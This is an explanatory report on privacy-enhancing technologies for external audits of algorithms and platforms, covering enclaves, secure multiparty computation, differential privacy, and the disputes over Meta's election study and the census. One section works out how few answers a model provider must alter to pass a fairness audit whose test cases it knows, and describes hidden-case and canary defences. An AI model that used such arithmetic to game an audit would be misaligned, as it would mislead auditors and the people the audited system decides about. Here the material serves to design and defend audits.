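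Researchers apply for confidential US federal data through a single portal, which received 317 applications in 2025. According to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), agencies took an average of 53 days to review an application for one agency's data (the official limit is 84) and 129 days for data from several (the limit is 168).

They don't capture the year's worst delays, though. Four agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets, mostly for lack of staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cancelled some projects already under way. The IRS's statistics division normally accepts applications every June but postponed them in 2025. A freeze on personnel work also put projects the division had approved in 2024 on hold. The portal itself stopped taking applications for about three weeks before a replacement due on 15 June 2026 (Standard Application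 Process' *A New SAP Portal is Coming!* (2026)).

NHS England now charges £25,000 for OpenSAFELY. The Bennett Institute describes this as a charge per project, while OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* calls it an annual licence fee, excluding VAT, so anyone planning a two-year study would need to ask whether they must pay once or twice. Applications for 2026 closed on 30 April, and applicants were due to hear by 31 May. But an advisory group was still considering that year's applications on 11 August, according to NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026), so some teams probably waited longer than promised. A funded university team can budget for the fee, but it would deter most campaign groups and freelance journalists.

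### How a hardware enclave works

Suppose a lender has no record of its applicants' ethnic origin, but a community organisation has a list of people who have stated theirs. The organisation doesn't want the lender to have its list, and the lender won't hand over its decisions. If both have a legal basis for using the data, they could compare the two lists in a hardware enclave:

1. Both parties read and approve a short program that matches the lists and calculates an approval rate for each group.
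2. A cloud company loads the program into the enclave. The processor isolates it from all other software on the machine and encrypts its memory, so the cloud company cannot read it.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. Each party checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. This check is called remote attestation.
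5. If the fingerprints match, each party sends its list in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
6. The program runs, and only the approval rates leave the enclave.

An attacker may still learn about the data from side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. In 2018, security researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves, including the keys used for attestation. Both parties also have to trust the manufacturer to design the chip well and keep its keys safe. An enclave also doesn't stop an approved program from revealing personal data in its output. If the program prints an approval rate for a group of one, everyone who reads it learns that person's result.

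*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy-enhancing software. They wanted to test a model without showing Anthropic the institute's questions or showing the institute the model's weights. The test ran in a secure enclave, which produced certificates that it had run only the code both sides had approved, and took less than two hours after setup. The model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without putting any real secrets at risk. An auditor could use the same arrangement to keep test questions about discrimination secret, so that a company couldn't train its model to pass them.

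### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without trusting a chip manufacturer. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many Black patients deteriorated without an alert from the same software. The true numbers are 12, 7 and 21. Each hospital splits its number into three shares that look random but add up to the number if one ignores the hundreds. It sends one share to each of three servers:

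| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 45 | 80 | 87 | 212 | 12 |
| Hospital 2 | 33 | 61 | 13 | 107 | 07 |
| Hospital 3 | 90 | 5 | 26 | 121 | 21 |
| Server's total | 168 | 146 | 126 | 440 | 40 |

Each server receives only one share from each hospital, and from that share alone the hospital's number could be anything from 0 to 99. The servers publish their totals, and the last two digits of the sum give the answer, 40. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, tested a version on a network of 1,000 nodes, each representing a user with a sleep score. The system calculated the average score in about 59 seconds and was set to stop if fewer than 500 nodes took part.

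This is useful for small groups. Under OpenSAFELY's rule, the second hospital could not release its count of 7, but the total of 40 would pass. The hospitals have to trust that the three servers won't pool their shares. If the first and third hospitals work together, they can also subtract their own numbers from 40 and learn that the second had 7. And if a hospital enters 2 instead of 12, the total will be wrong and the calculation won't reveal the error.

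### The trial at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

OpenMined has also tested remote analysis on real platform data. The project began in 2022 under the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and companies formed after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Twitter helped launch it, but the published results come from LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. Four outside researchers took part, according to *OpenMined*, a profile of the project on the UK government's website.

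The researchers first practised on mock data, then sent the platform a question, an explanation and their code. Staff reviewed these, ran the code on the company's own servers and returned only the results. According to OpenDP, whose software added the noise, LinkedIn set a privacy budget for the queries and provided about 70 million rows, each representing the post at the top of a user's feed in one session.

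OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations and that LinkedIn spread content more evenly. Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Technology, finance and law made up two to three times as large a share of LinkedIn posts as of US jobs. Wagh and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenMined, cite this skew as evidence that their system can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. But lawyers and programmers probably use LinkedIn more than cleaners do, so the same skew could appear even if the algorithm treated every post alike. To test the algorithm, the researchers would also need to know which posts it had ranked lower.

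The trial showed that outsiders can get useful answers from a large platform's records without seeing any rows. Beers and Toner add that this avoided an extensive legal review. The trial also confirmed the problem with practice data. LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many extreme values, so code that worked on the mock data had problems on the real data. The researchers had to send further queries to learn what the real data looked like.

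The platforms stayed in control because they could refuse any question. They had also agreed to take part, and Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, had pledged $500,000 to the research (OpenMined). A company that expects an embarrassing result may be less willing to take part. The researchers also could not confirm that the logs were complete. The possible future features that Beers and Toner list include ways to stop a company from deleting logs or swapping the audited model for another.

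### Why a secure environment does not show that the records are right

If the lender left 200 of group B's 920 refusals out of its file, the file would be only 1% shorter, but the gap in approval rates would disappear, as in the example of the withdrawn applications. Even an enclave that worked perfectly would then calculate the wrong answer, with a valid certificate. An operator can also leave out records by accident, as Facebook did with a dataset of shared links.

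Genuine records can still mislead if the system changed during the study. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on unusually favourable terms. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. One of these studies, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), randomly gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. It compared them with users who kept Facebook's usual algorithm from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the newest-first feed.

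Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had altered its usual algorithm during the experiment. Meta made 63 emergency changes to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, and the original study did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the changes might explain much of the difference between the two feeds.

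As a rough calculation, suppose the changes caused the whole 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment and had no effect on the newest-first feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been about 22% smaller than the other feed's, instead of 41%. The fall began 40 days into the 91-day experiment, which suggests a figure between the two, although a surge in election misinformation could have masked part of their effect. So the algorithm probably reduced untrustworthy content, but by less in normal times than the study's 41%.

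Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. After the challenge, Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and it and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The editor of *Science* said no correction was warranted, though he cared how people would cite the paper before the 2024 election (Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). These replies address whether Meta influenced the authors, but readers still had no way of knowing that the comparison group's feed had changed.

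Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the changes. A dated list of changes would have helped, and the EU's delegated act requires platforms to give vetted researchers change logs. Researchers can also run some experiments without a platform's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, by Tucker and Allen, discusses one such method. Tucker also co-wrote the disputed study.

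### Audits that hide which answers count

A company may also behave differently because it knows what an auditor is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts, ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts that appeared, so the problem looked smaller than it was.

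A company that knows which test cases an auditor will use has to alter very few answers:

$$\text{answers to alter} \geq (\text{true gap} - \text{permitted gap}) \times \text{size of the smaller group}$$

An auditor might test the lender's software on 1,065 people from each of two groups. If the true gap between the groups is 6 percentage points and the permitted gap is 2, the lender needs to alter only 43 of the 2,130 answers to appear to comply.

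Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test cases among others. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company records its software's answer to every one. The company then gives the auditor a fingerprint of the full table of answers, so that it cannot change any of them later. The auditor retrieves a random sample of the answers with encrypted requests, which the company's computer processes without revealing to the company which answers the auditor chose. Each request takes about a tenth of a second for a one-gigabyte table.

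Because the company doesn't know the sample, it has to alter answers throughout the table. The auditor also plants some "canaries", cases whose true answers they already know, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the company alters any of these, the auditor catches it. The chance of that is

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where the company alters $m$ of $n$ answers, the auditor has $k$ canaries, and $q$ is the chance that the company fails to recognise a canary.

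Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public datasets and calculated the chance of catching a company that hides half of its gap. With 20 canaries, the results included:

| Dataset and groups compared | Company knows the test cases | Test cases hidden |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 37% | 60% |
| Credit card defaults, by sex | 9% | 17% |
| Hate speech detection, by language | 0.6% | 1.1% |

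Hiding the cases often roughly doubles the chance of detection. The chance remains tiny in the hate speech test because the gap was under one point and the smallest group made up only 8% of the cases, so altering a few answers was enough.

The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the calculation assumes that a company seeking an 80% chance of passing alters more answers than it probably needs to. In the COMPAS test by race, the company removes the entire gap by altering 156 of 2,778 answers. An ordinary sampling calculation suggests that altering about 94 would give it the same 80% chance, and an auditor with 20 canaries would then catch it about 42% of the time rather than 60%. More canaries help in either case. With 50, even an auditor whose test cases the company knows would catch it 68% of the time.

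The method also tests only a model's answers to an agreed set of cases, so researchers need other checks for the decisions a company has already made about its customers.

### Checking a file against outside evidence

The easiest check is to compare totals with public figures. A US mortgage lender's file should match the applications it reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and a hospital's file should match its published admissions. Researchers should compare each group and each decision separately, because the 200 missing refusals would hardly change the lender's overall total but are 22% of group B's refusals. Researchers should also count records by month, because a sudden drop may mean that someone changed the software or lost data. Definitions have to match too, since a public total might include withdrawn applications. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of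 ethnicity recording* applied similar checks to the ethnicity records of 25 million patients in OpenSAFELY.

An operator can also commit to its logs in advance. Each night it calculates a fingerprint of the day's decisions and deposits it with a regulator, who learns nothing about the people in them. When researchers later receive the file in a secure environment, they recalculate the fingerprint. If anyone has added, removed or altered a row, the two fingerprints won't match. To handle requests for erasure, the operator can fingerprint each row separately, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess its contents, and then fingerprint the list of fingerprints. It can then delete one person's row and keep only that row's fingerprint. Commitments can't protect records from before the system started, and they don't show that an entry was true when the operator made it.

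Researchers can also check whether records that people have donated appear in the operator's data. Suppose the lender randomly removed 200 of group B's 920 refusals. If 12 refused applicants from group B donated their files, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 12 would be missing from the researchers' data. Donors from group A would not reveal this removal, so researchers should recruit people whose records an operator would have a motive to leave out. Donors should request their files only after the operator has committed to its dataset, because an operator that knows who they are could keep their rows and remove others. If the dataset is pseudonymised, an independent person with the key may have to find each donor's row. Donors' files also come from the operator and may repeat the same errors, so it helps if donors have kept their refusal letters.

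## Releasing data and results with differential privacy

Tables that pass an output check can still expose someone when a reader compares two of them. Suppose the lender publishes a table showing that it approved 22 of 40 applicants from a small subgroup of group B, then adds one late application and publishes 22 of 41. Every count is above OpenSAFELY's minimum of eight, but anyone who subtracts one table from the other learns that the lender refused the late applicant. Checkers can prevent this only by comparing each new table with every earlier one. Differential privacy, which LinkedIn used to protect its volunteers' answers about race, addresses this by adding random noise to results and limiting what all the results together can reveal about one person.

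### What the guarantee means

The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, $D$ and $D'$, which are identical except that one of them includes a certain person's data and the other does not. A randomised method $M$ of calculating results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

Under differential privacy, including or leaving out one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. The factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which is hardly a limit.

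The factor also limits how sure a reader can become that a particular person is in the data. If someone thinks it 50% likely that a colleague applied to the lender, results published at ε = 1 can make them at most 73% sure. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52%, and at ε = 10 it is above 99.99%. These limits hold even for a reader who already knows every other applicant's record, so having a voter roll like the one Sweeney bought would not raise them.

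### How much noise a result needs

The amount of noise depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change it. Adding or removing one applicant changes a count by at most 1. If the lender's largest loan is €50,000, one applicant could change the total amount lent by that much, so the total needs 50,000 times as much noise as the count.

The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number $x$ drawn from the distribution

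$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}$$

For a count, the scale $b$ is 1/ε. Adding a person shifts the curve of possible results by 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{1/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$, the most the definition allows. At ε = 1, 95% of the noise falls between −3 and 3. The lender might publish 19.3 refusals in the first version of its table and 17.8 in the second, and a reader who subtracts one from the other learns very little about the late applicant.

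Someone who could ask the same question a thousand times could average away the noise, so each release uses up part of the privacy budget. Near and Darais's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each, which together use at most ε = 1.

The lender must also choose whether the noise hides one application or all of a person's applications. If the noise guarantees ε = 1 per application, someone who applied ten times is guaranteed only ε = 10. Near and Darais consider this choice more important in many ways than the value of ε. To guarantee ε = 1 per person, the lender could keep one application from each person, or keep up to ten and add ten times as much noise.

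### The lending example with noise

The lender can answer the original complaint by publishing four counts, the approvals and refusals in groups A and B, each with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Each applicant appears in only one count, so publishing all four has a total privacy loss of ε. The protection is weaker against a reader who already knows that someone applied and wants to know the decision. Changing a decision alters two counts, so the limit at ε = 1 rises from 73% to 88%.

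For a group of $n$ people with an approval rate $p$, the noise adds a standard error of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]}}{\varepsilon n} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon n}$$

to the rate, where the simpler form works for rates near one half. The table compares this with the ordinary sampling error, in percentage points:

| Group | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise if 20 tables share ε = 1 |
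|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 people, 60% approved | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 people, 54% approved | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 people, 55% approved | 7.9 | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |

At ε = 1, the margin of error on the gap between groups A and B stays at 2.3 points. If the lender spreads the privacy budget over 20 tables about the same people, the margin rises only to 3.0 points, so a researcher would still detect the 6-point gap. But nobody could learn anything useful about the subgroup of 40 from one of those tables.

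Small minorities lose most because the noise is equally large for every count. A group 100 times smaller has 10 times the sampling error but 100 times the error from noise. Setting the two errors equal, for an approval rate near one half, gives

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon n} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Noise is the bigger problem only for groups of fewer than 4 people at ε = 1, fewer than 400 at ε = 0.1, and fewer than 1,600 at ε = 0.05.

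The lender can divide the budget unequally. If it assigns half to the table that includes the subgroup of 40, the noise for that subgroup falls from 50 points to 5. The other 19 tables then get about 0.026 each, which raises the noise for a group of 2,000 to 1.9 points. This seems worthwhile if the complaints come from the subgroup, but the researcher has to choose the split before seeing any results.

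### Margins of error that include the noise

Sampling error and noise are independent, so the researcher can combine their standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the subgroup of 40 at ε = 1, the combined standard error is √(7.9² + 2.5²) = 8.3 points, and the 95% margin grows from about 15 points to 16. Ignoring the noise when calculating the margin would make little difference at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 the correct margin would be more than three times the 15 points reported.

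To do this calculation, the researcher needs to know ε and the type of noise. An operator has no good privacy reason to keep either secret. The National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025) explains that the range of the noise can be public because an attacker still cannot know how much was added to any particular table.

The simple formula fails when the noise is large compared with the group. At ε = 0.1, there is about a 3% chance that the published approvals and refusals of the 40 people add up to zero or less, which makes the approval rate meaningless. It is safer to simulate the noise many times for a range of possible true counts and report every rate compatible with the published figures. Replacing negative counts with zero biases the results. If the lender had refused nobody in a group, the published number of refusals would then average 5 at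 ε = 0.1.

### Noise on each person's device

So far the lender has kept the true records and added noise only to what it published. This approach, called the central model, requires applicants to trust the lender with their data. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the company never receives a true answer.

For a yes-or-no question, a phone can use randomised response. At ε = 1 it reports the truth with probability 73% and the opposite otherwise. If a share $q$ of the phones report "yes", the estimated true share is

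$$\frac{q - 0.27}{0.73 - 0.27}$$

Nobody can tell whether a particular answer is true, but the estimate for the whole group is right on average. It is much less precise than an estimate from the central model. For 2,000 people, the total standard error is 2.4 points rather than 1.1 at ε = 1, and 22 points rather than 1.2 at ε = 0.1.

Local noise is pointless for loan decisions because the lender has to know them. It makes more sense for ethnic origin, which the lender may never have recorded. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* considers this use. In federated statistics, people's answers about themselves stay on their own devices. The company sends an approved query, such as how often a face-matching feature failed for people of each skin tone, and each device returns a noisy answer. The Partnership on AI recommends combining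 local noise with secure aggregation, a protocol that withholds the combined result unless it meets the privacy guarantee.

Apple asks people who add an identity card to Apple Wallet for consent to use their data to test for algorithmic bias. Those who agree can withdraw at any time, and Apple uses the data for 90 days. A short period limits how often a company can query someone but makes small groups harder to study. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a religious sect with 20 members among 500 users, all of whom would need to take part in the same period for an accurate analysis.

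The company could apply one privacy budget to all the queries it asks in a month, which stops analysts from tailoring a series of queries to expose one device. But if the budget renews every month, the privacy losses still add up. At ε = 1 a month, the total loss could reach about 3 for a person whose data remains available for 90 days, and 24 for someone who stays in the system for two years. Relying on consent also brings back the self-selection problem LinkedIn had with its volunteers.

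### Facebook's link-sharing dataset

The most ambitious release of platform data under differential privacy came from Social Science One, which the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily set up in 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook would supply data on its role in elections and democracy, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and a commission of academics would choose the projects. Researchers had to go through the commission, but according to Poynter (2019), they could then publish as they wished, with no additional restrictions from the commission or Facebook.

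The data took much longer than the partners had expected. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw unless Facebook delivered it soon. According to Social Science One, the first release covered about 32 million links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times, but it included only information about public sharing. The full dataset followed in February 2020, with more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links (infoDOCKET, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available for Academic Research*, 2020). By then Facebook had worked on the project for two years, with over 20 full-time staff, and spent more than $11 million (Facebook, 2020).

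Much of that time went into privacy protection. Social Science One's organisers explain in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they agreed to differential privacy to comply with "Facebook's interpretation of the applicable privacy laws". They also asked regulators to create a clear legal protection for such research and to require companies to share data. The noise added to the data was therefore partly a response to legal uncertainty, and a court or regulator might have accepted less noise.

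*Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of people who viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to each link, broken down by month, country, age and gender, and in the US by the political leaning of the pages people follow. A researcher could therefore compare what Facebook showed to women and men, but not to different ethnic groups. The noise protects single actions, such as one person's click on one link, so the most active users get less protection than everyone else. Social Science One promised that it "guarantees" nobody can be re-identified, which is too strong, because differential privacy only limits probabilities.

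The result is useful for studying large sets of unpopular links but not individual ones, though at least one political scientist called it more or less useless. If a typical link had 500 views in some category and the noise had a standard deviation of 1,000, the figure for one link would be useless. Over 10,000 such links, the total would be 5 million views, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 100,000, or 2% of the total.

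Noise can also distort an analysis. If a researcher uses noisy view counts to predict an outcome, and the noise varies as much as the true counts do, a simple regression will show only half the true effect. In more complicated models, the noise can exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* offers corrections, which are possible because Facebook disclosed how it generated the noise. The corrected estimates are right on average but less certain, as with the correction for wrong ethnicity labels.

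The data also had a far more serious flaw, unrelated to the noise. In September 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had left out about half of its US users. The missing users had too little contact with political pages for Facebook to estimate their leanings. Researchers had been using the full dataset for up to 19 months. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that its figures did not match Facebook's published report on its most viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

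Random noise averages out to about zero, so it could not have halved a national total. The users left in the data were more interested in politics than the missing ones, so a study of how much political misinformation Americans saw could have got a badly wrong answer, even with the right correction for noise.

### The dispute over the US census

The fiercest argument about whether noise treats small groups fairly has been over the US census. Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges some details between households in different places. The privacy consultant Ted recounts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau then found it fairly easy to reconstruct individual records from its published tables. The Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census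 because this method kept the statistics more useful than the others that prevented such reconstruction.

Many data users disagreed. Early tests alarmed people who worked with figures for small areas, and Alabama sued to block the method. The case was eventually dropped, and states across the country drew voting districts with the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide seats in Congress.

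The critics were right that data on small groups became less accurate. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau’s Privacy Protection* (2023), an independent assessment, found that the errors were generally no greater than other errors in the census but could be relatively large for places with few people. Errors were also larger for Hispanic and multiracial populations. But the older swapping method was about as inaccurate, so privacy protection had already been reducing accuracy for small groups, and the new method mainly made that loss visible.

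Another complaint was that the Bureau adjusted the counts after adding noise, to remove negative numbers and make the tables add up. The adjustments greatly reduced the error, but they also prevented users from working out a margin of error from the noise alone. Some small census blocks ended up with children and no adults, which hurt public trust.

The US government sided with the critics on 4 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. The agencies must instead prefer "coarsening" (rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. Supporters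 also find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise*. For example, a city official can see that a table uses ten-year age bands but not how far noise has moved a number.

Opponents of the ban reply that it will hurt the same small groups that the noise did. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) describes a census block with one Asian American household. Publishing exact figures would expose that household, and withholding them would leave the town without data. Swapping the household with one in the next block that differs only in race would protect it without changing the town's totals. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's move to differential privacy as its chief scientist, told Michigan Public that coarsening would "reduce the level of detail drastically". He has a stake in the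 method, but the Bureau also accepts that coarsening can mean less detail for small areas and groups. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), which represents many of the affected communities, had already defended differential privacy while admitting that it can make their data less precise.

For measuring disparate outcomes, adding noise to separate counts is better than coarsening the table. If a lender approves 30% of a subgroup of 40 people and 60% of the 960 others in the same category, a coarsened table shows only the combined approval rate of 58.8%, which is accurate but hides the disparity. With separate counts and noise at ε = 1, a researcher could still see that something was probably wrong. Exact figures also make it easier to reconstruct the records, because an attacker can treat the tables as a system of equations.

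The ban has already delayed data. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said it had no release date for the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its largest yearly survey. By mid-September it hoped to publish them later in the year (Jarosz, 2026, *ACS Data Delay*). The ban could also affect researchers who estimate ethnicity from surname and address, because their method needs the racial make-up of small areas. They can keep using the 2020 census tables, which the order doesn't affect, but those will become less accurate as people move. Outside researchers who analyse confidential data in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center may still add noise to their results if they state that their views are their own.

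### Who should choose epsilon

An operator that chooses ε alone can serve its own interests in two ways. It can pick a very small value, so that the added noise hides an embarrassing gap, or a very large one, so that it can advertise differential privacy while protecting almost nobody. The people in the records may want protection from exposure, but they may also want someone to find out whether the system treats them badly.

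Technical guidance narrows the range of suitable ε values but does not settle which one to use. According to Near and Darais, current consensus suggests that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, but experiments have found that values near the top of that range do not always provide meaningful privacy. The Partnership on AI likewise considers values above 10 to provide little or no meaningful privacy. NIST's final guidance, Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (March 2025), is worded more precisely than the draft. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy and usefulness, and that small groups may need more noise because they stand out.

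Howarth's point is in tension with the Partnership on AI's advice to prioritize the needs of the people most at risk of algorithmic harm. That may mean adding less noise, so that researchers can detect bias against them. Both are sensible, and which matters more depends on the group. People who risk violence if someone learns their religion may prefer more noise. If a lender keeps refusing members of a small language community, they may prefer an accurate result.

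A researcher can at least show how much privacy loss a given accuracy requires. To keep the noise from increasing the standard error by more than 10%, the table with the subgroup of 40 needs an ε of about 0.7. Twenty such tables would need a total ε of about 14, far above the conservative limit, so the researcher would have to pick the one or two comparisons that matter most. The body that approves the project could then set ε after hearing from the people affected, before anyone sees the results.

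Reviewers should ask for δ (delta) as well as ε (epsilon), because many systems use a looser definition of differential privacy in which δ allows the guarantee to fail completely in rare cases. With 20,000 applicants and δ above 1/20,000, a system that published one random applicant's full record would still satisfy this definition. A public list of the parameters companies use would help reviewers judge privacy claims. NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) invited comments on a plan for one.

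### Whether the results count as anonymous

Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA mentions differential privacy, so no value of ε by itself makes a release lawful. NIST's guidance helps organisations evaluate privacy claims, but it does not determine what HIPAA allows.

Under the GDPR, released results are anonymous if no one can identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A few approval rates computed over thousands of people and released at ε = 1 should meet the EDPB's three draft criteria, because a reader could hardly isolate one person, link them to other data or learn much from the inclusion of their record. A large release at ε = 20 needs closer examination. In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor was stricter and treated differentially private results as personal data for as long as the company kept the original records. That position is hard to reconcile with EDPS v SRB, under which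 identifiability depends on what the recipient can do.

Adding noise also doesn't remove the need for a legal basis, since the lender processes personal data when it calculates the results. A noisy answer from someone's phone can still be personal data if it comes with an account number.

HIPAA's Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove the listed identifiers, no matter how much noise it adds. A noisy table of missed alerts by race, state and year could qualify, but one by month and five-digit ZIP code would probably need expert determination. The expert could use a small ε as evidence that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small". The expert would also have to consider what else the hospital has released about the same patients, because earlier tables without noise may reveal what the new one hides.

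### Harm to groups and errors in the data

Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of having their own record in the data, but not from what everyone else's records show. If the lender publishes an accurate finding that people in one district repay less often, another lender could use it to refuse everyone who lives there, including people who have never borrowed. This harm doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, because leaving out any one resident's record would barely have changed the finding. Researchers who publish a difference in repayment can reduce the risk by also reporting possible causes, such as higher interest rates in that district, and by leaving out places that the study doesn't need.

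The guarantee also doesn't protect the original records, which a hacker could still steal from the lender's server, or ensure that they are complete. If 200 of group B's refusals were missing, as in the earlier example, the researcher could correctly account for the noise in the margin of error and still find no gap.

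## Answering a refusal made on privacy grounds

An operator may still turn down a researcher who offers to work in a secure environment and add noise to the results. Some refusals are justified. The best-known misuse of Facebook data began with an academic whose app collected it with Facebook's permission.

### How Facebook data reached Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends too, and it later estimated that Kogan's company had obtained data on up to 87 million people. Most of them had never heard of the quiz. The company passed data to an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on US election campaigns. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in 2015 and told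 the companies to delete the data, but did not inform the people affected until 2018.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The settlement included a 20-year order that requires Facebook to assess the privacy risks of new products, submit to outside assessments, and supervise the apps that receive its users' data. Facebook must cut off developers who won't certify that they follow its rules or can't justify their need for particular data.

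Kogan's company held its own copy of the data, so little besides a promise kept it from passing the data on. A secure research environment would have made that much harder. If the app had collected data only on the people who installed it, the file would have covered about 0.3% as many people. An operator that remembers this case can reasonably ask where the records will be kept, who could copy them, and whether they describe people who never agreed to take part.

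### A procedure for judging a refusal

Suppose an operator replies only that it can't share its records "for privacy reasons". A researcher can test that answer in five steps:

1. Ask for the exact provision, meaning the article of a law, the paragraph of an order or the clause of a contract. "The GDPR" is too vague to check.
2. Read whether the provision forbids the disclosure or only allows the operator to refuse.
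3. Establish whose privacy is at stake. It could be that of the people the system judged, of bystanders who appear in their records, or of the operator's business customers.
4. Offer a less intrusive design that would still answer the question, such as counts instead of rows.
5. If the operator still refuses, use whatever appeal, regulator or court is available, or ask another body that holds the same data.

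Many privacy exemptions have conditions, so their exact wording matters. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Decision 189/2026* (2026) explains that Scottish public bodies can withhold personal data under one such exemption if disclosure would breach a data protection principle. A body relying on it must therefore show that disclosure would cause such a breach, as well as that its records describe people. In Sweden, officials at the Social Insurance Agency consider how the circumstances of each case affect the risk of harm to the person concerned, according to Försäkringskassan's *Historikbilaga till vägledning 2001:3*. Swedish law also requires agencies to release information with restrictions on its use if those restrictions would remove the risk.

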